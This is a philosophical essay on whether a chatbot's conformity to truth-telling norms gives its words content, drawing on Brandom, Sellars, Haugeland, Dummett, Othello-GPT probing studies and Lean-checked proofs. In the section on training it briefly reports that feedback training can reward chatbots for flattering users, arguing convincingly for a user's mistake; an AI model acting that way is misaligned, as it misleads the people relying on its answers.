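# Whether conforming to the norms of truth-telling can give an artificial system's words content

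## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

In the philosophy of language, the content of a sentence, signal or mental state is what it says or represents, so that it can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about where content comes from. Practice-based accounts trace it to shared activity. On these accounts, the words "the bridge is closed" say that the bridge is closed because people use them in a practice with standards of correct use, above all the standard of telling the truth. Philosophers developed these accounts for human speakers. Chatbots, computer programs that answer questions in ordinary prose, now meet many of the same standards much of the time, but it is unclear whether that is enough to give their words content.

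Suppose a user asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, borrow this case from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. They ask only whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning, and set aside whether Claude itself means anything by it. The case raises at least three questions. The first is whether the sentence, on this occasion, states that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The second is whether Claude tells the user so, or the words merely come out of it, as they might come out of a loudspeaker. The third is whether Claude contains a state that represents Madrid as the capital, as a geography student's memory does.

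Even for people, showing that a sentence has content does not settle whether the speaker meant that content. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child at school but sends it to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse tests a patient at four. The doctor never meant to order a test, yet it would be odd to say that the nurse only imagined that the message meant something. The words had a content that the doctor did not intend to convey to the nurse.

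Whether a model's internal states represent the world is also a separate question from whether the model is a speaker that performs linguistic acts, such as assertions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the lists of numbers inside a language model can stand in the right relations to the world to represent it, but they expressly leave open whether such models perform linguistic acts. Other writers do not separate the two questions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to any calendar, and calls the output an assertion that claims knowledge. That description fits a colleague who guesses, but applying it to the model assumes that the model is a speaker, which needs an argument.

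A thing's content may be its own or borrowed. A traveller's memory that the last train leaves at ten has its own content, since it represents the departure whether or not anybody interprets it. The station timetable has borrowed content. Its ink is about trains only because the railway and its passengers use it that way. Borrowed content can still be quite definite. Leighton observes in *Do LLMs Speak?* that people draw inferences from maps and written notes, check them for correctness and act on them, though nobody thinks a map has a mind.

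*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the content of language models' output as borrowed. It argues that the models work entirely on text that people have already connected to the world, through bodily experience and shared practices, and that they add nothing to the connection. On that view the Madrid sentence may well be true, but the system contributes none of its content. It is less obvious whom the system borrows from. A bank's employees chose the wording of its form letter, but, as Stone and Stojnić point out, no engineer chose the form or the content of a chatbot's reply. If the reply borrows its content, it must borrow from English speakers in general.

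### The practice-based argument

A practice is a shared activity, such as queueing at a bakery, in which performances count as correct or incorrect. A move is a performance that counts as something within a practice, as raising a hand at an auction counts as bidding. The raised hand is a bid because of a constitutive rule, a rule without which the activity would not exist. Placani reports that the philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context C" and contrasted them with regulative rules, which govern behaviour that exists anyway. Speed limits are regulative because people could drive before there were any, whereas nobody could castle before there was chess. Reiland notes in *Constitutive Rules* that many philosophers think languages such as English and speech acts such as assertion (putting a sentence forward as true) also owe their existence to rules.

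The most important practice in the argument that a machine's speech has content is truth-telling, which means stating what is so and relying on what others state. The philosopher David Lewis described it as a convention of truthfulness and trust.

1. A practice fixes what the moves in it say. Among speakers of English, to put forward "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is to state that Madrid is the capital of Spain.
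2. The system conforms to the norms of that practice.
3. Whatever conforms to the norms of a practice takes part in it, so that its performances count as moves.
4. So the system makes moves in the practice, and they have the content that the practice fixes.

The closest published argument to this one is in Gubelmann's *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024). On Gubelmann's view, only the norms of a community of speakers explain why "this is a dog" can be used to make a claim and "tkr br drkg" cannot. Gubelmann argues that these norms give expressions their meaning and leave patterns in what people write, so a model trained on enough writing can learn the patterns, infer the norms from them, and thereby pick up meaning. Gubelmann adds that models' steady success at linguistic tasks favours this picture over theories on which words must be connected to things before they can have meaning.

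That supports the opening premise and partly supports the claim that the system conforms, but it gives little support to step 3. An anthropologist, for example, may learn every rule of a village court and predict its judgments perfectly without being able to issue one. Gubelmann's own conclusion is weaker than step 4 and leaves open whether models understand meaning.

The argument therefore depends on what conforming has to involve and whether it makes the system a participant. Conforming to a norm means behaving as the norm requires, for whatever reason, while following it means behaving that way because the norm requires it. A driver whose engine dies at a red light conforms to the traffic law, while a driver who brakes because the light is red and red means stop follows it. Conforming can also be more or less reliable. The stalled car has conformed once, by accident, and will roll through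 the next red light if the engine recovers. A car with a sensor that stops it at every red light will keep conforming, though it may not understand the law. Someone who defends step 2 has to say which of these cases the system resembles, and over what range of questions.

Step 3 has met more direct resistance. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes "norm conformance" from "norm participation". A captioning program that outputs "there is a tiger" when given a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm of English, to the extent that it is accurate. When a person says "there is a tiger", others can correct them, perhaps because the animal is an oversized tabby. The person can then defend the claim, take it back, or argue about what counts as a tiger. Schlangen holds that these exchanges ground language because in them people treat the norms as reasons that they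 can offer and dispute.

Schlangen was writing about the systems of 2022, and later chatbots do revise their answers when users object. Leighton therefore distinguishes responsiveness to norms (tracking, adjusting and repairing) from ownership of norms (treating one's claims as commitments one must answer for). Leighton holds that language models have only responsiveness, but that this already makes them participants of a limited kind. Accounts that follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, on which speakers keep score of what each is committed and entitled to, require more. Shapiro explains in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* that, on Brandom's view, someone who asserts a claim takes on an obligation to justify it if challenged.

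A further difficulty arises even for philosophers who define assertion by a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* stresses that, on such definitions, an utterance is an assertion because it is subject to the norm. Conforming to the norm is not necessary for assertion, since a liar breaks it and still asserts. Conformity does not look sufficient either. A cat that nudges a pawn one square forward has broken no rule of chess, but it has not played chess. A defender of step 3 might answer that conformity on a large enough scale is good evidence that a system is subject to the norm, or that people make the system subject to the norm by treating it as if it were, but both answers rely on something besides conformity.

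### What the norm of truth-telling requires

So far "telling the truth" has stood for a single norm. In fact philosophers dispute what the norm of assertion is. Since Timothy Williamson's work in the 1990s they have usually given it the form "One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*", where *p* is the thing asserted and *C* is the condition in dispute. The main candidates are these:

- assert only what is true;
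- assert only what you know;
- assert only what you believe;
- assert only what you are justified in believing.

Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, discusses a case that distinguishes the candidate norms. Maria owns too many watches to remember, so she keeps a careful inventory. A guest asks whether she has a certain 1990 Rolex. She looks it up, finds it listed and says yes. Small changes to the story show where each norm's verdict on her answer differs from the others'.

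| What happens | Truth | Knowledge | Belief | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list is right | met | met | met | met |
| The list is wrong, for once | broken | broken | met | met |
| The entry is a slip of the pen, but she happens to own the watch | met | broken | met | met |
| The list is right, but she has a groundless conviction that the watch is gone | met | broken | broken | met |
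| She never looks, persuades herself that she has one, and is right by luck | met | broken | met | broken |

The slip of the pen has the same structure as the well-known example of someone reading the correct time off a stopped clock. The groundless conviction resembles the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist teacher who, out of respect for the evidence, tells a class that humans evolved. The teacher has good grounds for the statement but does not believe it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the justification norm permits this because it requires only that believing the claim would be rational.

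In a 2013 study by John Turri, over 80 per cent of participants said that Maria should not tell the guest she has the watch when the inventory is wrong, against 3 per cent when it is right. This supports a norm that demands truth only if participants took "should" to refer to rules, and the word can also refer to goals. When Marsili and Wiegmann repeated the experiment, 180 of 202 participants said that she should not, and were then asked why. Half of those 180 had to choose between two explanations. Of that half, 64 per cent said that Maria would fail in her aim of telling the truth without breaking any rule, and 35 per cent said that she would also break a rule. Graham concludes, partly from further experiments on reasonable but false statements, that ordinary speakers do not require truth of one another. The follow-up answers alone show only that Turri's result cannot settle whether they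 do, and about a third of those who chose an explanation did think that Maria would break a rule.

Step 2 demands more of a machine under some norms than under others. Anything that outputs sentences can conform to the truth norm, whatever goes on inside it. Conforming to the belief norm requires having beliefs, and so does conforming to the knowledge norm, on the usual view that knowledge involves belief. A philosopher who favours either of these two norms must therefore settle whether a chatbot has beliefs before asking whether it conforms. The justification norm lies somewhere between, since good evidence can support a statement that its producer does not believe, though it is unclear what it would mean for a system without beliefs to have evidence.

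### Other explanations of content

Several theories of content do without norms of this kind. Paul Grice began with the speaker's intentions. To tell you that the shop is shut, I must intend you to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because you recognise it. Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor held that a state represents whatever reliably causes it, much as a smoke alarm's circuit registers smoke. For Ruth Millikan, a state represents what it has the biological function of representing, and others extend the idea to functions that come from design or training. Leighton, who surveys these theories, thinks each is useful for some purposes but warns against requiring a system to satisfy any of them before it counts as using language. Yet on widely accepted views, Mallory observes in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, chatbot outputs should be meaningless because chatbots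 have no communicative intentions and don't follow conventions. Stone and Stojnić, among others, reject that conclusion.

### How language models are trained

Whether a language model conforms to a norm of truth depends in part on how its developers made it. They first train a base model, a large network of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the piece that came next more probable. This procedure scores predictions of true and false sentences in the same way.

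To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers train it further to answer users. In one standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate sample answers, a second program (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. Raters often prefer true answers. But Stone and Stojnić, discussing chatbots that flatter their users, note that non-expert raters also often prefer an answer that argues convincingly for a user's mistake over one that would disappoint the user. *The Polite Liar* argues that this training method rewards politeness to the user over justification. A chatbot might thus conform to a norm of truth, or to a norm of giving people what they like to read. Both norms require the same answer when a user asks for the capital of Spain, so we cannot tell from a correct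 answer which norm the system conforms to.

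## Board-game programs and machine-checked proofs

Board games and formal proofs have explicit rules, and a machine can check every performance against them, so there is less doubt about which norm a system conforms to. If conforming to norms can ever turn a system's outputs into moves, it should do so in these cases.

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. An IBM engineer moved the pieces for the computer, following the moves shown on its screen. The moves still counted as Deep Blue's, and nobody had to settle first whether it understood chess.

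The constitutive rules of chess define the things that a move involves, such as pawns and kings. Gustafsson (2014) discusses Wittgenstein's remark that a pawn is the sum of the rules for its moves. The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar point about the king. One norm sets its starting square, another requires the player to protect it from attack, another allows it to castle, and all of them concern the same king. Haugeland (2013) used the term "role" for something that figures in many connected norms in this way. A bottle cap can fill the king's role if the wooden piece goes missing.

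Deep Blue made moves, while the cat that nudged a pawn did not, because people had arranged for Deep Blue's output to count by giving it a seat, a colour and a clock. Neither the rules nor skill explains the difference. A program that picked legal moves at random would lose nearly every tournament game, but it would still be making moves, because people would have made the same arrangement for it. In Searle's terms, the arrangement supplies the context in which the output counts as a move. Conformity only determines which outputs can count once that context is in place, so even in chess, step 3 of the argument depends on an arrangement made by people.

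Chess also falls short of what the argument requires, since a move is neither true nor false. Deep Blue only changed the position when it moved its knight, whereas a spectator who reports the move says something with content.

### Othello-GPT

Chess programs usually have the rules built in. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) investigated what a network could learn from game records alone. They used Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

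Othello-GPT was a small language model with a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square except the four that are filled at the start. Each game was a string of these words. The training set-up included no information that C4 lies next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random.

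The researchers then gave each version the beginnings of unfamiliar games and checked whether the next move it rated most probable was legal. The version trained on random games gave an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time and the version trained on championship games 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain these results, because a model trained afresh without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still erred only 0.02 per cent of the time on sequences absent from its training data.

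To test whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small programs that take the network's internal numbers partway through a game and classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong, while the same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights got more than 25 per cent wrong.

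A probe may find information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black, and let the computation continue. If the network used this information, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves included. The original predictions, judged against the altered boards, had averaged 2.68. The method worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

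Later work revised one part of this and confirmed the rest. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes do succeed if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, as Li and colleagues had done. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all recovered the layout of the board, with similar internal features.

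### Whether a game supplies a norm outside the text

A match between internal states and a board is not enough for the states to represent the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that, with enough ingenuity, one can match almost any two structured collections of things. They also require that the states carry information about the thing represented, and that training kept the states because they carry it. The thing represented must also lie outside language, a requirement they discuss using games.

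They distinguish the proximate function of a model like Othello-GPT, which is to predict the next word in the record, from an ultimate function it may acquire during training, which is to predict a legal move. Learning the rules is the most efficient way to predict the record, so training favours states that track the position. The two functions diverge when a transcript contains an illegal square by mistake. A model that predicts that square succeeds at predicting text but fails at predicting legal moves, because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, whatever the text contains.

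One objection is that this only gives the model a grasp of relations among symbols, like grasping "and" by knowing which inferences it allows. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that discs, squares and positions are not parts of language but parts of the game, which has a small world of its own. A critic can accept this and still deny that the game's world counts as the real one. In a later blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the argument from prediction alone as more tentative than their argument from further training, and as most plausible in formally constrained domains. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them that what matters is how representations connect to things in the world, but considers the problem unsolved.

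The objection has force because the position in an Othello game is a function of the moves so far. Nobody placed a disc on a board in the 20 million random games, and Li and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that computes the position from the moves. The rules therefore supply a norm that differs from matching the text, but the rules and a transcript together settle whether any output meets it. That is good evidence that Othello-GPT's states are about positions in Othello. It is weak evidence that text about cities could give a model states about cities, because earlier sentences don't fix where Madrid is in the way that earlier moves fix where the black discs are.

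### Holding to the rules

Haugeland thought that behaving as the rules require, however reliably, leaves out something essential. His essay *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998) is about the kind of rule that could govern telling the truth. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, sets out Haugeland's case against two simpler accounts.

On a biological account, a creature's signals are correct when they do what evolution selected them to do. Haugeland imagines an insect-eating bird whose species avoids yellow butterflies because it evolved where most of them were poisonous. A healthy bird in good light rejects a rare yellow butterfly that is harmless. Haugeland holds that biology gives no ground for calling this a mistake about poison, because the bird is working as it should. Toribio replies that the bird has misrepresented the butterfly without malfunctioning, but is not answerable for the error.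 In Toribio's view, a trained logician would be answerable for asserting that St Louis is larger than London while knowing that London is larger than Paris and Paris larger than St Louis.

On a social account, a performance is correct when the community accepts it. This works for greetings, since whatever everyone treats as a proper greeting is one, but it fails for truth because everyone can be wrong about the same thing.

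Haugeland models his own account on games. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, a critical essay on his book, explains that he divides a player's abilities in two. Mundane skills let a player recognise and handle the pieces, for example by seeing that a rook that was on a1 is now on c2. Constitutive skills let a player tell whether what they have seen accords with the rules. No rook can get from a1 to c2 in one move, so something has gone wrong. The player must also be committed to the rules, which Haugeland describes elsewhere in the book as "a resolve not to stand for it" when things fail to accord with them. A committed player finds out what happened and puts it right, or gives up the game if that proves impossible.

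An ordinary chess program has much of this, since it can register where the rook is and reject an impossible move, but it has no resolve. If a programmer changed one line so that rooks moved diagonally, the program would enforce the new rule just as well, and nothing in it would treat the change as a loss. A chess program takes no responsibility for anything, and in the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland treats responsibility as the defining feature of human intelligence.

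This is a good reason to deny that the program is a player in Haugeland's sense, but a poor reason to deny that it makes moves. If Deep Blue made no moves, then Kasparov's replies were not moves in a game either, and he did not lose the match. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Daniel Dennett remarks that there is nothing to blame Deep Blue for on the chessboard, because cheating is unthinkable for it, yet it is clearly the best candidate for the credit for beating Kasparov. There would be no credit to assign if it had made no moves. Similarly, a bored child who would happily cheat if the adults left the room still makes moves.

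Haugeland can fairly answer that somebody has to hold to the rules. Kasparov, the arbiter and the engineers all did, and if nobody had ever insisted on the rules of chess, the machine's output would not have been a move. So a practice needs people who are committed to it, but a move need not come from one of them.

The comparison with games is less helpful for understanding error. Haugeland accepts that, strictly speaking, there are no illegal chess moves. Pushing a rook from a1 to c2 is not a move in the game at all, so it does not break the rules within the game. On that view, Othello-GPT's rare illegal outputs were not moves, even bad ones. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* points out that this carries over badly to belief. If beliefs had to be rational in the way that chess moves have to be legal, nobody could have inconsistent beliefs, but nearly everybody does. Similarly,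 a false statement is still a statement, so being true cannot be a condition of being a statement in the way that being legal is a condition of being a move.

### Truth and winning

Michael Dummett's paper *Truth* (1959) instead compares truth with winning, which fits better because a losing move is still a move. Dummett imagines a description of a board game that gives the starting position and the permitted moves, then sorts the final positions into "win" and "lose". Unless we already know what those words mean, the description leaves out that players aim to win. The same rules would also fit a variant in which everyone tried to lose. In Dummett's view, a theory that only sorts sentences into true and false has the same gap, because the concept of truth includes the fact that we aim to make true statements.

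Othello-GPT is an unusually clear example of behaviour that fits more than one rule, a problem that extends well beyond board games. Some people play Othello in reverse, so that whoever ends with fewer discs wins. The legal moves are the same, so the 20 million random games are records of reverse Othello as much as of Othello. Neither the games nor a model trained only on them favours one version over the other. The championship games do contain some evidence of the aim, because experts were trying to win. When Li and colleagues mapped which squares influenced each prediction, the model trained on random games depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the championship model also drew on many others. But the championship model's task was still to predict what people who wanted to win would do. AlphaZero, which its developers trained by rewarding victories, comes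 closer to having the aim itself.

If a program printed only true sentences, a full list of its output would not show whether anybody puts the sentences forward as true. A school might use them for handwriting practice, or ask pupils to write down the opposite of each one. Dummett imagined people who expressed the same thoughts as we do but denied them instead of asserting them. If those people had produced the program's sentences, every sentence would be a false denial. The list omits the fact that people use such sentences to inform one another, and rely on them.

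The practice of making statements can have truth as its aim even if some speakers don't aim at truth. A chess player who loses a game on purpose still makes moves, and a liar still makes statements, because the aim belongs to the practice. A program with no aims could likewise make statements if people treated its sentences as statements. But those sentences would then be statements more because people rely on them than because the program has a record of printing truths.

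### A proof that Lean accepts

Formal proof is the most favourable case because every permitted step in a sound formal system leads from truths to truths, so anyone who follows the rules throughout ends with something true. Rules give no such guarantee in chess, where a legal move may lose, or in English, where a grammatical sentence may be false.

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theorem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad*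 + *bc*. For larger tables, both are calculated from the products of every possible selection of one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such products, but a well-known shortcut computes its determinant in a few thousand multiplications, because the minus signs allow nearly everything to cancel. VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. More exactly, for any polynomial *p*, there is a size *n* at which every method of computing the permanent by additions and multiplications takes more than *p*(*n*) operations.

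A Lean version of such a proof consists of definitions, a formal statement and a long series of steps. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows by the rules of Lean's logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. If every step passes, the text is a proof of the formal statement, whoever or whatever wrote it. Its status as a proof depends only on the text and Lean's rules, whereas the status of Deep Blue's moves also depended on Deep Blue being a player in a game.

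The kernel checks only the formal steps, not the claim about permanents that mathematicians read in them. If someone replaced the word "permanent" throughout the file with "teapot", the kernel would still accept the proof. A definition that spells out the sum of products connects the file to permanents, and a person has to check that it matches what mathematicians mean by the word. A mismatch can be subtle. In an arithmetic circuit, the kind of calculation that VP ≠ VNP is about, later steps may reuse an earlier result as often as they like. If a definition allowed each result only one use, a correct proof would still pass, but the theorem would concern a more restricted kind of calculation and would be weaker than VP ≠ VNP. Complexity theorists recognise the theorem of November 2026 as the one they had been looking for. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called it the most important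 result of the year in the field so far.

So the words of the proof have content, and the practice of mathematics does much to fix it. It is harder to say how much of that content is borrowed. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a word like "and" may have no meaning beyond its place in a structure of inferences. If the word "permanent" is like that, the formal definitions alone give it its content, and mathematicians only recognise it. Yet even then the content would belong to the text. A program that listed the consequences of Lean's axioms, starting with 0 + 0 = 0, would produce only proved truths without telling anyone anything. Whether the system that wrote the proof of VP ≠ VNP claimed the theorem is a further question, and mathematicians already disagree about whom to credit.

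Lean's kernel needs only the file to check a proof, and a referee needs only the list of moves to check a game of Othello. Ordinary truth-telling can't be checked from a record alone. "The bridge is closed" may have been true when the speaker set out and false by the time the listener arrives, so somebody has to go and look at the bridge. A highway authority's database can support the sentence, but the database entry is another statement, which some official got right or wrong. Agreement among everyone in town doesn't settle the matter either, because they may all have heard it from the same official.

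## A parrot that says "red": conforming to a norm and taking part in a practice

Suppose a trainer shows a parrot hundreds of objects and gives it a nut whenever it squawks "red" at a red one. After some months it squawks "red" at tomatoes, postboxes and fire engines, keeps quiet at lemons, and makes no more mistakes than a person would. Unlike Othello-GPT, which had only records of games, the parrot responds to the things themselves. For this one word, it conforms to the norm of truth as well as anybody does.

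Robert Brandom uses such a parrot in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later books to ask what a person who says "red" does that the parrot doesn't. His answer is that the person can use the word in reasoning. Reliability can't be the difference, because the example makes both equally reliable. Iron also responds reliably to damp air by rusting, but nobody thinks that it classifies the air as damp. Brandom reaches his answer through an argument about what norms are, much of which builds on the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars.

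### Behaviour that training has shaped

A honeybee's dance fits a pattern that directs other bees to nectar. Unlike a dancer who intends each step of a waltz, the bee doesn't intend the pattern. But the fit is no accident, because colonies whose bees danced differently found less food. Sellars discussed this example in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) and called such behaviour pattern-governed. He later applied the term to training. A trainer who rewards only the right squawks gives a parrot a habit that exists because it fits a pattern, though the parrot doesn't know the pattern exists.

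Pattern-governed behaviour lies between merely conforming to a norm and following it. A car that stalls at a red light conforms by luck, whereas the parrot conforms because its trainer knows what "red" is for and has used that knowledge to shape the parrot's habits.

Sellars distinguished what ought to be the case from what someone ought to do, and this distinction explains the trainer's role. In his example, clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. A clock can't obey this rule, but the rule implies that whoever looks after the clock ought to wind it and set it right. In the same way, "this parrot ought to squawk at red things" puts an obligation only on the trainer, because having an obligation requires being able to recognise the circumstances and act because of them. Children learning colour words start out much like the parrot, with parents who encourage some noises and discourage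 others. A few years later they tell a younger brother that lemons aren't red. On Sellars's view, they have by then taken on the obligation to keep the pattern going.

A chatbot's answers are pattern-governed too. Its developers strengthened the tendencies that led to outputs they wanted, whether they were rewarding truth or only their raters' approval. The developers have the trainer's obligations, but Sellars's account doesn't settle whether the chatbot could ever acquire obligations of its own, as the child does.

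### Why a norm is neither a rulebook nor a regularity

Brandom rejects two simple views of what a norm is. On the first, every norm is a rule that people apply, whether they read it in a book or recite it silently. He borrows the objection from Wittgenstein:

1. Suppose that a performance is correct only if it accords with a rule.
2. People have to apply a rule to the case in front of them, and they can do so correctly or incorrectly.
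3. Applying a rule is therefore a performance too. By step 1, it is correct only if it accords with a second rule, about how to apply the first.
4. People have to apply the second rule as well, which calls for a third, and so on without end.

Someone following the rule "say 'red' only of red things" might consult a colour chart when unsure which things are red. The chart helps only if they hold it next to the object in ordinary light and compare the right patch, and a written instruction to do that would also have to be applied correctly. At some point people must be able to apply a rule correctly without consulting anything. Sellars had noticed a related problem about learning: if learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would already need to know a language to understand them.

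The other simple view is that a norm is just a regularity in what people do. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is the source of the standard example here. A woman has done many sums, all with numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. Kripke defines another operation, "quus", which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If the norm is just the regularity in those answers, it doesn't make 125 correct and 5 a mistake.

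The same argument works for any answer. If she had said 126, her behaviour would have fitted an operation that agrees with plus everywhere except at 68 and 57. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many regularities, and whatever someone does next will continue some of them. So if being correct only meant continuing a regularity, nobody could make a mistake.

The woman's dispositions cover sums she never did, but they don't settle what she meant by "plus", because people are also disposed to make errors. If she tends to forget to carry, she is disposed to answer 115 rather than 125, and a theory that takes the norm from her dispositions must call 115 correct. It doesn't help to say that by "plus" she meant putting two heaps together and counting the result. Kripke asks what she meant by "counting", since her past counting also fits a deviant operation that gives 5 for large combined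 heaps, so explaining one rule by another leads back into the regress.

The parrot's squawks also fit many patterns. If it squawks at a deep orange sunset, it could be making a mistake about red things or correctly picking out things that are red or nearly red. It is natural to call the squawk a mistake because the trainer withholds the nut. Conforming always means conforming to a particular norm, and the parrot's behaviour alone does not determine which one.

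Brandom concludes that norms exist in practices before anyone writes them down, because people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. Critics object that the same problem arises for this treatment, since a trainer has withheld nuts only finitely many times and those refusals also fit many patterns. Brandom answers that treating something as a mistake can itself be correct or incorrect, so he never reduces norms to behaviour. Some readers find this evasive, and *Brandom on the sources of normativity* counts the chapter where he argues for it among the least satisfactory in the book. But the two negative arguments don't depend on his solution, so they remain a problem for anyone who hopes to show, from a record of outputs alone, which norm a system conforms to.

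### Keeping score

Brandom distinguishes what a person says from the act of saying it. Many people can say that cats are mammals, for example, but each of them performs a separate act in saying it (Brandom 2025, *Reasoning and Representing*). His theory has to explain both the content and the act. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, he identifies the content of a claim with its role in reasoning, which consists of what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out. In Gubelmann's example, someone who says "This ball is red" must accept that it is not white all over, whereas someone who says "This ball is old" need not. This is one of the many differences that make up the difference in meaning between "red" and "old".

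Making a claim changes what other people may hold the speaker to. The speaker becomes committed to the claim and to whatever follows from it, including consequences the speaker hasn't noticed. Entitlement is the speaker's right to the claim. Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Someone who challenges a claim asks the speaker to show entitlement to it, and the speaker usually responds with a reason, which is itself a further claim. Scorekeeping means tracking each participant's commitments and entitlements.

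Suppose Nadia and Ben are in a shop, where Nadia wants to buy a red scarf for her sister. Ben's score for Nadia might be as follows.

| What happens | Nadia's commitments | Her entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| She looks at a scarf and says "This is red" | The scarf is red, and so not white all over | Entitled to both |
| Ben objects that the shop's lamps make white things look red | No change | Suspended until she answers |
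| She replies that the label reads "scarlet" | As before, and the label reads "scarlet" | Restored, with the label as her reason |
| She takes the scarf to the door and says that in daylight it is white all over | Red, not white all over, white all over, and labelled "scarlet" | Not entitled to either colour, since the claims are incompatible |
| She withdraws "This is red" | White all over, and labelled "scarlet", so the label is wrong | Entitled to all of it |

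The first entry comes from perception. Nadia judged the scarf red by looking, not by inference, and Ben took her to be entitled to the claim because people with normal sight are usually right about colours. Sellars thought that the speaker must also know that such reports are reliable. For Brandom, it is enough if the scorekeeper knows this.

There is also a link from language to action. While Nadia was committed to the scarf's being red and meant to buy a red one, she had a reason to take it to the till. Once she withdrew the claim, she no longer had that reason, and she put the scarf back. Sellars called the two kinds of link language-entry and language-departure transitions.

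Scores differ from person to person. An assistant who knows about the lamps would have denied Nadia's entitlement from the start. Entitlement can also pass between people. If Nadia had phoned her sister in the first minute to say the scarf was red, the sister could have told a friend, and sent the friend to Nadia if the friend doubted it. When people rely on what others say in this way, the person who said it first remains answerable for it.

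### What the parrot lacks

In the shop, the parrot squawks "red" at the scarf under the lamps, just as Nadia does, so it has the link from perception. But nothing follows for the parrot from having squawked. If the trainer has also taught it "white", it may squawk both words at one scarf without any conflict between them. It doesn't take Ben's remark about the lamps as a challenge, and it can't offer the label as a reason. After squawking, it does nothing except wait for a nut. It also doesn't treat anyone else's "red" as something to rely on or dispute.

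A blind customer who knows how the parrot was trained can still infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, just as anyone can infer a fire from a smoke alarm. The customer, not the parrot, then makes the claim and has to answer for it. If the shop came to rely on the parrot in this way, the squawk's content would be borrowed, as a bell's would be if the shop used one instead.

Brandom's account is less definite about how much reasoning is enough. The trainer could teach the parrot to squawk "coloured" after "red", then not to squawk "white" after "red", then to fall silent when someone mentions the lamps. Each is one more trained response, and none seems to be the point where the parrot begins to speak. But a child's understanding also grows in small steps. A language model resembles a parrot whose trainer kept going until the responses covered most of what people infer from most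 of what they say.

### Systems that do draw inferences

The name "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues gave language models in 2021, is therefore misleading in one respect. Brandom's parrot can report but can't infer, whereas a model trained only on text infers without having seen anything. In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre, and explains that the question was about Paris, Texas. The model then switches to the Texan city and its replica of the Eiffel Tower. The parrot in the shop couldn't make that kind of adjustment.

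In 2024 Gubelmann still doubted that models were good at drawing and labelling valid inferences. Models have since written long mathematical proofs in which Lean's kernel accepts every step, which leaves little room for that doubt. Gubelmann also proposed a test of inferentialism, the view that words get their meaning from their role in inference. It would count against the view if models became superhuman at inference but failed at most other language tasks, such as summarising a text. Instead, models have improved at both together. This fits inferentialism, but other theories of meaning would hardly have predicted a different result.

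Some systems now take in photographs and operate other software, which gives them something like the links that connect words to perception and action. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* replies that an image file is another representation made by people, so adding pictures only gives the system more material to borrow from. This is convincing for a captioned photograph on a website, but less so for a live camera pointed at the scarf, because nobody has described the scarf's colour in that picture.

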